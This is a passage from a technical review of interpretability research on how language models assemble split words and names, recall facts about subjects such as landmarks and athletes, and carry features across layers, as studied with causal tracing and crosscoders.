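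A model with learned positions can favor nearby, related tokens from its first layer. If the larger GPT-2 models do the same, they have some information about relative position long before layer 7, where they close 80 percent of the gap for two-piece words. They might then be slow because a general preference for nearby tokens brings in more than the one token that matters. The test might also explain part of the delay. Kamoda and colleagues found that GPT-2's vector for the very first position is unusual and can draw attention to the first token, though nearby tokens overcome this effect as the text gets longer. Busigin and Pinter patched words at the very start of the input, where the effect would be strongest.

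Kamoda and colleagues analyzed attention in only one layer, so they don't show what the model computes from "sap" and "iens" once it has linked them. Their analysis also leaves open how attention heads avoid merging neighboring tokens that are already complete words.

### Retrieval or continuous composition

Kaplan and colleagues agree that attention first gathers the pieces of a word at the last position, but in their account the MLP layers then retrieve the word's representation from an inner lexicon and add it to the residual stream. They describe many of the words in this lexicon as absent from the tokenizer's vocabulary.

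Llama 2 7B distinguishes words from non-words. Using the state at the last piece, a simple classifier could tell real words from shuffled pieces with 89 percent accuracy at layer 13, compared with only 61 percent using the second-to-last piece. Comparing the MLP layers' outputs with the embeddings of whole words showed that for misspelled words, which the tokenizer breaks up, the correct word appeared in the MLP outputs a few layers before it appeared in the residual stream.

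The researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", found the MLP updates that matched the whole word, and set them to zero. This affected only about 5 percent of the layers, or one or two per word, but the share of words they could identify in the residual stream fell from 85 to 18 percent. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen updates had little effect.

The method partly guarantees that result, because removing vectors that resemble a word makes the stream resemble the word less. In a second test, which avoids this problem, the researchers split the names of countries and asked the model for their capitals. Accuracy fell from 88 to 74 percent after random ablations and to 41 percent after ablations of the updates that matched the country's name. The model evidently uses these updates, but the drop would be the same whether the MLP layers retrieved a stored name or computed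 it from the pieces.

Busigin and Pinter multiplied the output of the layer 1 MLP at the second piece by a factor α between 0 and 4. Average canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1 and then declined. Because they found no threshold or step, they rejected discrete retrieval and concluded that the layer transforms its input continuously.

The experiment can't support this conclusion, because it changes the output after the layer has finished computing. Suppose that the layer is a pure lookup table. It finds the entry for the word and adds a stored vector v to the stream r, and the correct result is r + v. If r and v are equally long and at right angles, the cosine between r + αv and the correct result takes these values:

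| α | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

A completely discrete lookup thus gives the same smooth rise and fall. The curve does show that later layers respond gradually to the amount of MLP output they receive. To test for a gate, researchers would have to scale the input, for example by slowly increasing the signal from "po", and check whether the MLP output grows gradually or jumps. They would have to test each word separately, because an average over many words with different thresholds would also look smooth.

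The two accounts are closer than the word "lexicon" suggests. Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon, which combines several vectors to form a word, unlike a dictionary with one entry for each key, and can store a word in more than one layer. If features share neurons, as in the grid of twelve phrases, every word is a sum of contributions from neurons that also contribute to other words, so "retrieving" a word and "computing" it are the same operation. Either way, the weights must contain some information about individual words, because the model can tell real words from shuffled pieces.

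*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) found that models often assemble words in stages. For example, a tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The researchers could recover "Lay" at "ay" in the first layer, and "Layla" at "la" in the fifth. They infer that the inner lexicon is compositional, with parts of words as intermediate units. However, a model could also produce this result by looking up an entry for "Lay" and then one for "Layla".

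In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) ran the two pieces of a word through a model separately, added the resulting vectors, and checked whether the sum matched the whole word after a rotation fitted on other words. This worked well at all depths in Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse. In two Llama 3 models, it worked only moderately at the embedding layer and hardly at all after that. When the model read both pieces together, the sums also matched well in Llama's middle layers, which the researchers take as a possible sign of memorization. But by those layers, the vector at the second piece may already represent the whole word, so the sum would match whether the model had memorized the word or composed it.

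A better test would use new words that follow familiar patterns. A model that depends on stored entries should fail on them, while one that has learned general rules for combining pieces should often succeed.

### Names that never had a token of their own

Canonicity requires a single-token version of each word, so Busigin and Pinter had to exclude every word and name that always takes several tokens, including "Golden Gate Bridge". They say it is an open question whether the same mechanism handles them.

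Kaplan and colleagues tested words that the tokenizer always splits. They took the hidden state at a word's last piece, inserted it into a new prompt as if it were a single token, and asked the model to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B wrote out the whole word in 64 percent of cases. For 77.4 percent of the words, a state from at least one layer worked, so one vector was usually enough to identify a word. No layer worked for the remaining 22.6 percent, so the model may not form a unified representation of every word.

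A name made of complete words poses a further difficulty because its parts already have meanings. The "or" in "po|or" means little by itself, but the model has to make "Bridge" more specific while still representing it as a bridge. The method Busigin and Pinter used for ordinary word pairs could test part of this, since it needs no single-token reference. Researchers could copy the layer 1 attention output at "Bridge" from "Brooklyn Bridge" into "Golden Gate Bridge" and measure how far the later representation moves toward Brooklyn. If it moved about as little as "a cat" does toward "the cat", layer 1 would not be assembling this name the way it assembles split words.

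## How names of landmarks and athletes collect facts

"Space Needle" has no single-token version, so researchers cannot check its assembly as they did with "poor". But they can check whether facts about the tower appear at some position in the text, and at which layer. A typical test prompt has a subject ("The Space Needle") and a relation ("is in downtown"), and the model must supply the attribute ("Seattle"). The standard account of how the model gets from the prompt to the attribute dates from 2022 and 2023 and is based on models with at most 20 billion parameters. Later studies have revised parts of it.

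### Tracing "Seattle" back to "Needle"

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching called causal tracing, mainly on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which hid from the model what the prompt was about. They then restored the original residual stream at one position and one layer and measured

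indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

where P is the probability of the correct attribute.

Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the average probability from about 27 to 8.5 percent. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the name, at layer 15, raised it by 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. This effect in the middle layers at the end of the name was the new finding. Late layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model's answer is read from there.

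To find out which components were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten neighboring layers at a time, because restoring single layers had almost no effect. At the last token of the name, restoring MLP outputs recovered 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. In another test, they restored the stream at this token but held its MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring states from the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while restoring states from higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not cause this change. The middle MLP layers therefore add something to the name that the model needs for its answer.

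As with "Nobel Peace", however, restoring only one of two words may have no effect even if the model needs both, so a weak effect at "Space" doesn't mean that position is unimportant.

The last token isn't always decisive either. The state at "Windows" matters most when the model names the maker of Windows Media Player, and the state at "Mitsubishi" matters most when it names the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. In both names, that one word is enough to suggest the answer. A model could likewise locate the Golden Gate Bridge without combining "Golden Gate" with "Bridge", since the Golden Gate is a strait at San Francisco. Asking what year the bridge opened would better test whether the model combines them.

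Meng and colleagues also tried to change facts. They treated the second matrix of an MLP layer as a memory that returns a stored vector for each subject, and edited that matrix in one middle layer so that the model would, for example, place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard set of questions, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer in 99.8 percent of cases. But the Bau Lab course page *Factual Association* describes a later finding that editing weights away from where causal tracing locates a fact can also change it, so a successful edit shows that a layer can supply a fact but not that the model had stored it there.

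### From the name to the answer

A fact that appears at "Needle" still has to reach the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this route in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", followed by "Apple".

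The researchers stopped the last position from attending to selected earlier positions, over nine neighboring layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. When they blocked the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60 percent. Blocking the remaining words cut it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. From these and further tests, Geva and colleagues derived three steps:

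1. Early MLP layers enrich the last token of the name with information about the subject.
2. The relation reaches the end of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in later layers use the relation to extract the attribute from the enriched name.

Geva and colleagues found evidence for enrichment in the words that the stream at the end of the name would predict. They multiplied this stream by the model's final matrix, as if it had left the last layer, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 XL's list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The researchers then counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose over the layers to nearly 50 percent, compared with 4 percent for the average of the name's token embeddings in GPT-2 XL.

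Setting ten neighboring early MLP layers to zero at this position lowered the share by about 88 percent. Doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30 percent. The second drop is surprisingly small if the last position depends on attention for the rest of the name. Heads in other layers may have moved information about the earlier words to this position, or the last word alone may have led to many related words.

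The measure also counts related words whether or not they reflect facts about the subject. GPT-2 XL's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contains "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Enrichment evidently adds loose associations along with facts about the subject.

For the third step, Geva and colleagues looked for layers whose output at the end of the prompt, taken alone, had the model's answer as its top token. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer did this in 68.2 percent of the prompts, and at least one MLP layer in 31.3 percent. Blocking attention to the name reduced the figure for attention layers to 30.2 percent. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the enriched name, so attention did more than pass on the top-ranked token.

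When the researchers gave the attention heads an early version of the name, from before most of the enrichment, the heads extracted the answer up to 50 percent less often, so they depend on what the MLP layers have added. But the heads also seem to store facts themselves. In 30 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, the weights of a single head linked one of the name's tokens to the answer. Beckmann and Queloz were therefore right to allow, in their account of the bridge, that attention heads may also recall facts.

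### Joining first and last names

In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind examined the enrichment step in much more detail for one kind of fact. They asked Pythia 2.8B whether each of 1,500 athletes played baseball, basketball or American football. Athletes are a good test because many people share a first or last name, so the model usually needs both. The researchers kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent, though some of these answers may have been lucky guesses.

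They then removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its ability to name the sport. They began at the end, where one head in layer 16 (counting from zero) reads the sport from the last token of the name. They replaced the rest of the computation with a linear readout calculated from this head's weights, and accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 percent. The same readout was already about 90 percent accurate when applied at layer 6.

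The readout still worked fairly well when the input was only a start marker and the name, so the model looks up an athlete's sport even when the text contains no question about it. Attention after the first two layers also mattered little. With no surrounding text and the outputs of all later attention layers fixed at their averages, accuracy was 85 percent at layer 6 and up to 94 percent when the researchers kept more layers.

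Heads in layers 0 and 1 therefore do most of the work of bringing the names together. For athletes with one token for each name, the researchers could reduce this part of the model to a sum:

x = A(first name) + B(last name) + constant

A and B are two different tables, each with one vector per token, so "Duncan" as a first name gets a different vector from "Duncan" as a last name. From the sum of the first-name and last-name vectors, MLP layers 2 to 6 could produce the correct sport for 86 percent of the athletes.

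Addition alone can't identify a person, just as it can't identify a two-word phrase. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan together contribute the same four vectors as Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, so if a linear readout puts both real players above its threshold for basketball, it must also put at least one of the invented people above it. Because the researchers removed the later attention, only the MLP layers can combine the names. This is stronger evidence that attention and MLP layers have separate roles than the patches on split words, although some of the 86 percent may come from names that indicate the sport on their own.

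### The search for neurons behind the lookup

The project's main goal was to explain how the five MLP layers map an athlete's name to their sport. Google DeepMind's researchers think they mostly failed, but they ruled out two simple explanations.

When the researchers cut the connections between the five layers, performance fell considerably, especially when they cut connections from layer 2. This counts against the hypothesis that each neuron recognizes names on its own, like the neuron that fires for "Golden Gate" and "bridge" together, with several athletes sharing each neuron. If that were true, the layers would work in parallel, and cutting the connections between them should do no harm.

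A neuron that recognizes Michael Jordan should also matter about equally for everything the model has learned about him. The researchers ablated neurons one at a time and recorded the effect on nine facts about Jordan. Neurons that mattered for one fact generally didn't matter for another. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year he was drafted into the NBA and the year of one of his Olympic appearances, perhaps because both answers are years.

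In a third test, they measured how much a neuron's response to a full name exceeds what its two parts would explain:

excess = r(Michael Jordan) − r(other first name, Jordan) − r(Michael, other last name) + r(neither)

Here r is the neuron's average response. The excess is 0 for a neuron that just adds its inputs and 1 for a perfect AND. Among the neurons that most directly affect the sport, a neuron's own nonlinear function typically accounted for about 23 percent of the excess. The rest was already in its input, so earlier MLP layers must have begun to combine the names.

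The results did not fit the other explanation, a form of hashing. In this account, the first few MLP layers would convert every name into an arbitrary code, nearly at right angles to all the others, and later layers would look up the sport for each code. Probes could not read the sport from the stream until the lookup began, and the early layers would treat real and made-up names alike. Instead, probes for the sport improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, and the MLP layers produced larger outputs for known names. A weaker version of hashing may still be true, because the outputs of most of these MLP layers were 60 to 70 percent of the way from a pure sum of first and last name to having no such additive structure.

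One neuron, number 6045 in layer 5, does have a fairly clear role. It responds more strongly to a baseball player than to another athlete about 89 percent of the time. Fixing its activation at the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. However, it also responds to the word "External" in "External Links" in Wikipedia articles, and part of its function is to amplify information about baseball that earlier layers have already written.

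The researchers suspect that there may be little more to explain. Tim Duncan's sport has almost no bearing on George Brett's, so the model has to memorize each pairing separately, and nothing in particular about training then favors a tidy scheme over a tangled one. The researchers also had only 1,500 names for interpreting about 50,000 neurons, so another team with more data might get further. For athletes at least, Beckmann and Queloz's idealized MLP layer, with a single neuron for the Golden Gate Bridge, is too simple, because the lookup takes several layers that depend on each other.

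### Whether the words of the name disappear

If the last token of a name comes to represent a person or a landmark, the residual stream at that token may no longer need to record the words in the name. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested this in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. For every layer, they trained linear probes to identify the token at the current position, the three tokens before it and the one after it. They trained the probes on a random sample of 428,000 tokens, most of which were not the last tokens of names.

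On thousands of factual prompts, the probes became much less accurate in the early layers at the last token of a subject, both for that token and for the ones before it. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, they became worse at identifying both "Star" and "Wars". The drop didn't occur at "Star" or at tokens outside the name. The same pattern appeared at the ends of names in Wikipedia articles and of words that the tokenizer had split.

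One possible cause is that a later layer cancels the old token by adding the negative of its vector. If the stream at "Bridge" contains 0.8u, where u is the direction that marks the token as "Bridge", adding −0.8u removes this representation of the word and can leave the new direction for the landmark in place.

The probes can't distinguish such a cancellation from interference. If the layer leaves 0.8u unchanged but adds a landmark vector that happens to raise the probe's score for "Tower" to 0.9, the probe will output "Tower" even though the model has erased nothing. The model could also store the words in a different form at the ends of names, which probes trained mostly on other tokens would miss. Feucht and colleagues looked for an imbalance in the training data that could explain the drop and found none. To show that the model removes the old token, they would have to find a component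 that writes its negative.

They also tried to use the drop to list the units that a model treats as single items. For each token, they calculated

δ = p₁ − p₉

where p₁ and p₉ are the probabilities that the probes at layers 1 and 9 assign to the correct token. A sequence scores highly if its own tokens become harder to read and tokens just before it do not. From 500 Wikipedia articles, the method extracted about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B, of which 44.9 percent were split words or names. For Llama 3 8B it extracted about 900, and only 5 percent were. It also missed most of the split words and names in the articles. The drop is therefore a common trace of names and split words, but a poor way to recognize them.

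Feucht and colleagues add that a model can identify a landmark before the last token of its name. After "The", "E" and "iff", it may already represent the Eiffel Tower. A model could likewise begin to represent the Golden Gate Bridge at "Gate".

### Several sources for one answer

In the last of the three steps, the model uses the relation to select the right attribute from everything it has gathered about the subject. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found a less selective process in Pythia 2.8B. They calculated how much each attention head directly adds to the logit of every possible answer, and split this amount by the position the head copied from.

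Some heads draw almost entirely on the subject and promote a fact about it whether or not that fact answers the prompt. For example, one such head promotes "basketball" in "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads draw on the relation and promote many answers of the right type, such as a long list of countries, largely regardless of the subject. A third group draws on both the subject and the relation. MLP layers also promote answers that fit the relation.

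With invented numbers, the logits for "The Colosseum is in the country of" might look like this:

| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| From the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The subject supports Italy and Rome equally, and the relation supports Italy and Spain equally, so only Italy receives support from both. If these were the only three tokens, a softmax would give Italy a probability of 47 percent from either contribution alone and 79 percent from their sum. The model can therefore favor Italy without any component that detects the combination of subject and relation.

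This also suggests another reading of Geva and colleagues' finding that the correct answer was some attention layer's top token in 68.2 percent of prompts. They measured the combined output of all heads in a layer, so the answer could rank first in that sum even if no single head had selected it.

However, the separation between subject and relation isn't complete. By the time heads copy from the words of the relation, those positions have already received some information about the subject. Chughtai and colleagues also report preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so their clearest results may be partly specific to small models.

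All these accounts assume that a head can use the last token of a long name as it would use a one-token name. Elhelo and Geva (2024) tested this assumption in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They used a head's weights and the model's token vectors to calculate which tokens the head would promote for any given token. A head that ranked "Paris" highly for "France" and "Cairo" highly for "Egypt" would score well on the country-capital relation.

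The scores identified heads that the model uses. In Pythia 12B, ablating the heads with the highest scores for capitals reduced accuracy on questions about capitals from 97 percent to zero but did not harm accuracy on other relations. Ablating the same number of random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95 percent.

Elhelo and Geva had calculated the scores from single tokens only. They then gave GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Pythia 12B names with several tokens and compared the scores with what the heads actually promoted at the last token. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, counting tests with and without surrounding text separately, the correlation was no more than 0.05 below that for one-token names. In the other 11, it was up to 0.13 lower, but never below 0.63.

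Heads that link countries with one-token names to their capitals thus tend to do the same for countries with longer names. The model must have put the last token of those longer names into a form the heads can use. But the correlations compare heads, so they don't show which names the link works for. In some names, the last token alone may also be enough to identify the country.

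## One feature followed across layers with crosscoders

The dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet shows the bridge direction at a single depth, and the experiments on factual recall show that related information accumulates in a name's representation over many layers. Neither shows whether a single feature grows stronger from layer to layer. It also isn't obvious what "stronger" would mean, because quite different processes can produce the same vector in a middle layer.

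### Four histories of one direction

Suppose layer 5 is the first to write a feature for the bridge at the position of "Bridge". At least four things could happen next:

- Written once: layer 5 writes the whole feature, and it stays in the stream because nothing cancels it.
- Written again: layer 5 writes the feature weakly. Layers 6 and 7 detect it and add more of the same direction.
- Turned: layers 6 and 7 move the feature to a new direction without changing its strength.
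- Formed jointly: layers 5, 6 and 7 each detect "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" for themselves, and each contributes a third of the feature.

The table below uses made-up numbers to show how the stream's component along the direction that layer 5 wrote might change. The last column gives the component after layer 7 if researchers delete layer 5's contribution.

| History | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 7 after the deletion |
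|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written once | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Written again | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Turned by 45 degrees per layer | 3 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Formed jointly | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

A dictionary trained on the stream after layer 7 would find a feature of strength 3 in all four cases. Measuring every layer separates the first and third cases from the others, but only the deletion distinguishes "written again" from "formed jointly".

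The joint case is called cross-layer superposition. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) explains why it is plausible. Two successive layers both add their outputs to the residual stream, so they are almost parallel branches, except that the later one can also read what the earlier one wrote. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can spread one step over several layers. In the grid of twelve phrases, for example, the three neurons for "social security" could be in three different layers. Their outputs would add up to the same total, as long as each layer could still read both words.

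### Strength relative to the rest of the stream

Attention and MLP layers read a normalized copy of the stream. The usual layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so a feature's effect on the next layer depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream. Doubling the whole stream doesn't change what the next layer receives.

If the residual stream has a norm (length) of 20, a component of size 2 is 10 percent of that norm. If the norm grows to 60 and no layer changes the component, its share falls to 3.3 percent. Later layers would have to raise the component to 6 to keep its share at 10 percent. So the feature in the table that rises from 1 to 3 might not gain any share, and the feature written once might lose share even though its component never changes.

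Norms do tend to grow this much. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) found in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that the average norm rises with depth in the models they studied, most of them from the Pythia family. In GPT-2 XL, the norm grows by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, so it triples in 25 layers and grows almost fivefold over the whole range. However, the norm falls in some of EleutherAI's models.

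Nobody is sure why the norm grows. One suggestion is that normalization hides an old vector's true size, which makes the vector hard for a layer to cancel. It would be simpler to make old information matter less by writing each new vector a little larger. If this is right, a feature that has to persist for many layers needs some component to keep amplifying it.

### One latent with a decoder vector for every layer

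Researchers could follow a feature through the network by training a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer, but they would then have to work out which latents in different layers represent the same feature. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example that applies to the Golden Gate Bridge. If features for "Golden Gate" and "bridge" are present in five successive layers, and MLP layers combine them into a third feature present in the last three, the separate autoencoders need 13 latents to represent three features.

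A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that covers many layers at once. Its encoder adds up readings from all of them:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ(1) · x(1) + eᵢ(2) · x(2) + … + bᵢ)

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, and eᵢ(l) is the direction along which latent i reads it. The decoder then rebuilds each layer from the same activations, using a different vector dᵢ(l) for each layer:

x̂(l) = c(l) + f₁d₁(l) + f₂d₂(l) + …

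Training minimizes the reconstruction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

L = Σₗ ‖x(l) − x̂(l)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢ(1)‖ + ‖dᵢ(2)‖ + …)

The length of dᵢ(l) shows how strongly the latent contributes to layer l, and its direction can change from layer to layer.

The penalty adds up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors. A latent with a vector of length 1 in each of four layers incurs a penalty of 4λ per unit of activation, the same as four separate latents with one such vector each. Lindsey and colleagues could instead have used the length of the four vectors concatenated, which is only 2, but training would then favor latents that span several layers. With the sum, the penalty doesn't favor merging separate latents into one. The dictionary's limited size still favors it, since each merger frees latents for other features.

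A crosscoder latent has one activation per token, shared by all layers, so its profile over depth is the same in every text and only the overall scale varies. If the model assembled the bridge concept early in one sentence and late in another, the crosscoder would show the same compromise profile for both.

A crosscoder treats a feature as the same across layers if it is active on the same tokens. The latent for the bridge might have a decoder vector in layer 1 only because the residual stream at those tokens already contains the word "Bridge". The feature's direction would then appear to rotate over the following layers, when in fact the early vector represents the word and the later ones represent the landmark.

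The encoder in the main experiment reads both early and late layers, so the crosscoder doesn't follow the order in which the model computes. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this version acausal and contrasts it with causal versions, which predict later layers from earlier ones. Lindsey and colleagues also tried a partly causal design, in which each latent reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. This design needed a dictionary three to four times as large to match the acausal version.

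### Decoder strength and direction over 18 layers

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on every layer of an 18-layer language model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a clearly lower loss. The layers must therefore share much structure, which the separate autoencoders store repeatedly. The crosscoder needed more computation to reach the same loss, about twice as much at large compute budgets.

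The researchers then plotted the lengths of the decoder vectors for 50 randomly chosen latents. Most peaked in one layer and declined on both sides of it, sometimes abruptly but often gradually. Many latents had substantial decoder vectors in most or all layers. The researchers also restricted each latent to a window of neighboring layers and widened the window from one layer to all 18. The loss changed fairly evenly, without leveling off at any width, so there was no typical span.

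The decoder vectors may get shorter after the peak because the residual stream grows, even if the model doesn't remove the feature. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations before training so that all layers would count about equally. A feature that stays the same size in a growing stream therefore gets shorter decoder vectors at later layers. If the stream's norm grew as quickly as in GPT-2 XL, these vectors would lose about half their length over 17 layers without any layer acting on the feature. The rise before the peak is more informative, because growth of the stream alone would shorten the vectors.

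Lindsey and colleagues consider the gradual rise consistent with cross-layer superposition, but point out that one layer could also produce the feature unambiguously and the next could amplify it. To decide between these explanations, they write, researchers would ideally analyze the circuits involved. They present the whole study as preliminary, comparable to results shown at a lab meeting.

For most latents, the direction of the decoder vector also drifted substantially across layers, even where the vector remained long, though the vectors of different layers were still far more similar than chance would predict. Some latents kept a nearly fixed direction wherever they were strong, while others persisted through the whole model as their direction changed rapidly. The researchers conclude that residual connections don't simply carry these features along passively, so most of the features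 can't just be written once and left unchanged.

A second experiment suggests how a feature's direction changes across layers. The crosscoder read the residual stream before one MLP layer and reconstructed both that stream and the layer's output. The latents fell into three clear groups: those found only in the stream before the layer, only in the layer's output, or in both. Latents in the third group had somewhat similar directions in the two places, but the similarity was low on average and varied widely. Lindsey and colleagues infer that MLP layers pass on many features without any nonlinear change but write them along a different direction.

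A layer can change a feature's direction without erasing anything. If the residual stream contains a vector of length 1 and the MLP layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.5, the sum points 27 degrees away from the original and is 12 percent longer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, crosscoders distinguish features that persist unchanged from those that later computation modifies. That distinction needs care, since a feature that changes direction may still carry exactly the same information.

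The latents found only in the MLP output come closer to what the account of the bridge feature requires. Lindsey and colleagues often found that these latents represented something more abstract than their strongest inputs did. One responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", while each of its inputs responded to one of these words in particular contexts. This observation is anecdotal, and it concerns a category that covers several words. Recognizing a landmark's name is a different task, because the layer would need all the words together.

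### Seven Copenhagen latents in a row

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a clearer case of amplification. The researchers gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". They first replaced each MLP layer with its own dictionary and traced which latents activated which. One path of length seven consisted entirely of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next in a later layer. They then used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the crosscoder in which each latent reads one layer and helps rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This reduced the chain to latents in layer 1. The average path length for the prompt was 3.7 steps with the per-layer dictionaries and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

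The shorter description is easier to read, and a single missing latent can't interrupt the path. But it omits how latents interact across layers. In the longer graph, the Copenhagen latents activated a latent for Denmark, after which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the model itself does this, the city's representation grows partly because a fact about the city feeds back into it. In that case, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, the collapsed graph would be unfaithful to the model.

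The training objective encourages this collapse. Unlike the crosscoder's penalty, the one used here depends on the length of all of a latent's decoder vectors concatenated. For seven vectors of length 1, that length is about 2.6, compared with a total of 7 for seven separate latents. The penalty also levels off for strongly active latents, which favors merging further. A single latent therefore incurs a lower penalty whenever the later writes are predictable from the first, even if the model computes them one after another. The collapse is evidence that the seven latents carried largely redundant information, but not that the model writes "Copenhagen" only once.

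If the same dynamic held for the Golden Gate Bridge, the bridge feature would activate "San Francisco", which would then strengthen the bridge feature. In Beckmann and Queloz's account, influence runs only from the name to its facts.

### Which layers a latent depends on

Researchers have since trained crosscoders on open models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them to compare training snapshots of a model, rather than layers, to find out when it learns a feature. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) tested whether crosscoder latents draw on several layers. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B.

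Their test hides one layer at a time from the encoder and records the relative change S(l) in a latent's activation. They then compute

functional coherence = (S(1) + … + S(8)) / largest S(l)

which is 1 if the latent depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends on all eight equally. A latent that loses 80 percent of its activation without one layer and 10 percent without each of the others scores 1.9. The average for standard crosscoders was about 2. When Demou and colleagues applied the same formula to the lengths of the decoder vectors, the average in Pythia 410M was above 7. A latent can thus appear to span the whole range while its activation depends on about two layers.

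Demou and colleagues take this as a failure to learn features that span layers. But if a feature persists unchanged through eight layers, an encoder can read it from any one of them. A low score shows which layers the crosscoder gets its information from, and the model may hold the same information in other layers too. The even spread of the decoder vectors also differs from the peaks in the 18-layer model. Demou and colleagues' crosscoders covered only middle layers and had no penalty on the length of each decoder vector, because they enforced sparsity by keeping a fixed average number of latents active.

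They tied the weights of different layers together and hid layers at random during training so that latents would draw on more layers. Average functional coherence roughly doubled. In Gemma 2 2B, one of the resulting latents responded to "Philadelphia", "Pennsylvania", "Maryland" and "Florida" and scored 6.9, while a latent for digits scored 1.0. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, 3,319 latents in this model's modified crosscoder had a shared meaning, compared with 405 in the standard one.

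Hiding layers at random trains the encoder to gather the same information from several layers, so redundancy is expected. The score of 6.9 therefore doesn't establish that Gemma builds its representation of American places over seven layers. Tying the weights without hiding layers didn't raise coherence, but it produced latents that classified texts better, with an average F1 of 82 percent in Gemma compared with 73 percent when the researchers also hid layers. They trained each variant only once.

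### One direction for all layers

Lawson and colleagues instead trained a single ordinary autoencoder on the residual streams of all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. Each latent has the same direction at every layer but a separate activation at each one, so its strength at a given token can rise and fall with depth. They had considered feeding in all layers together, as a crosscoder does, but rejected the idea because a latent's activation could then not vary from layer to layer.

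The researchers expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on, as they would if each feature were written once and then persisted. Over ten million tokens, a typical latent was active at many different layers, but at any single token it was usually active at only one. The variance of the layer at which a latent was active was only 1 to 10 percent as large within a single token as over all tokens. If a latent's activations had a standard deviation of 5 layers overall, those at one token would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 1.6 layers.

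The drift that Lindsey and colleagues found would explain this, because a latent with a fixed direction stops detecting a feature whose direction changes. Fading would also explain it, because the autoencoder kept only the 32 strongest latents at each layer, and a feature that stays the same size while the residual stream grows can fall out of the top 32 but still be present. Lawson and colleagues' result therefore doesn't mean that most features last for only a layer or two.

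Part of the drift could come from the measurement. In *SemRF*, a theoretical paper, Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026) warn that a representation may seem to move between layers when only the coordinates for reading it have changed. They propose measuring all layers against one fixed set of reference vectors, after checking how well these fit. Lawson and colleagues had tried to correct for such changes with a learned linear map that translates each layer's residual stream into the last layer's coordinates. The correction spread the activations at single tokens over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern remained. A coordinate change common to all features is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drift, at least if it is one that this map can undo.

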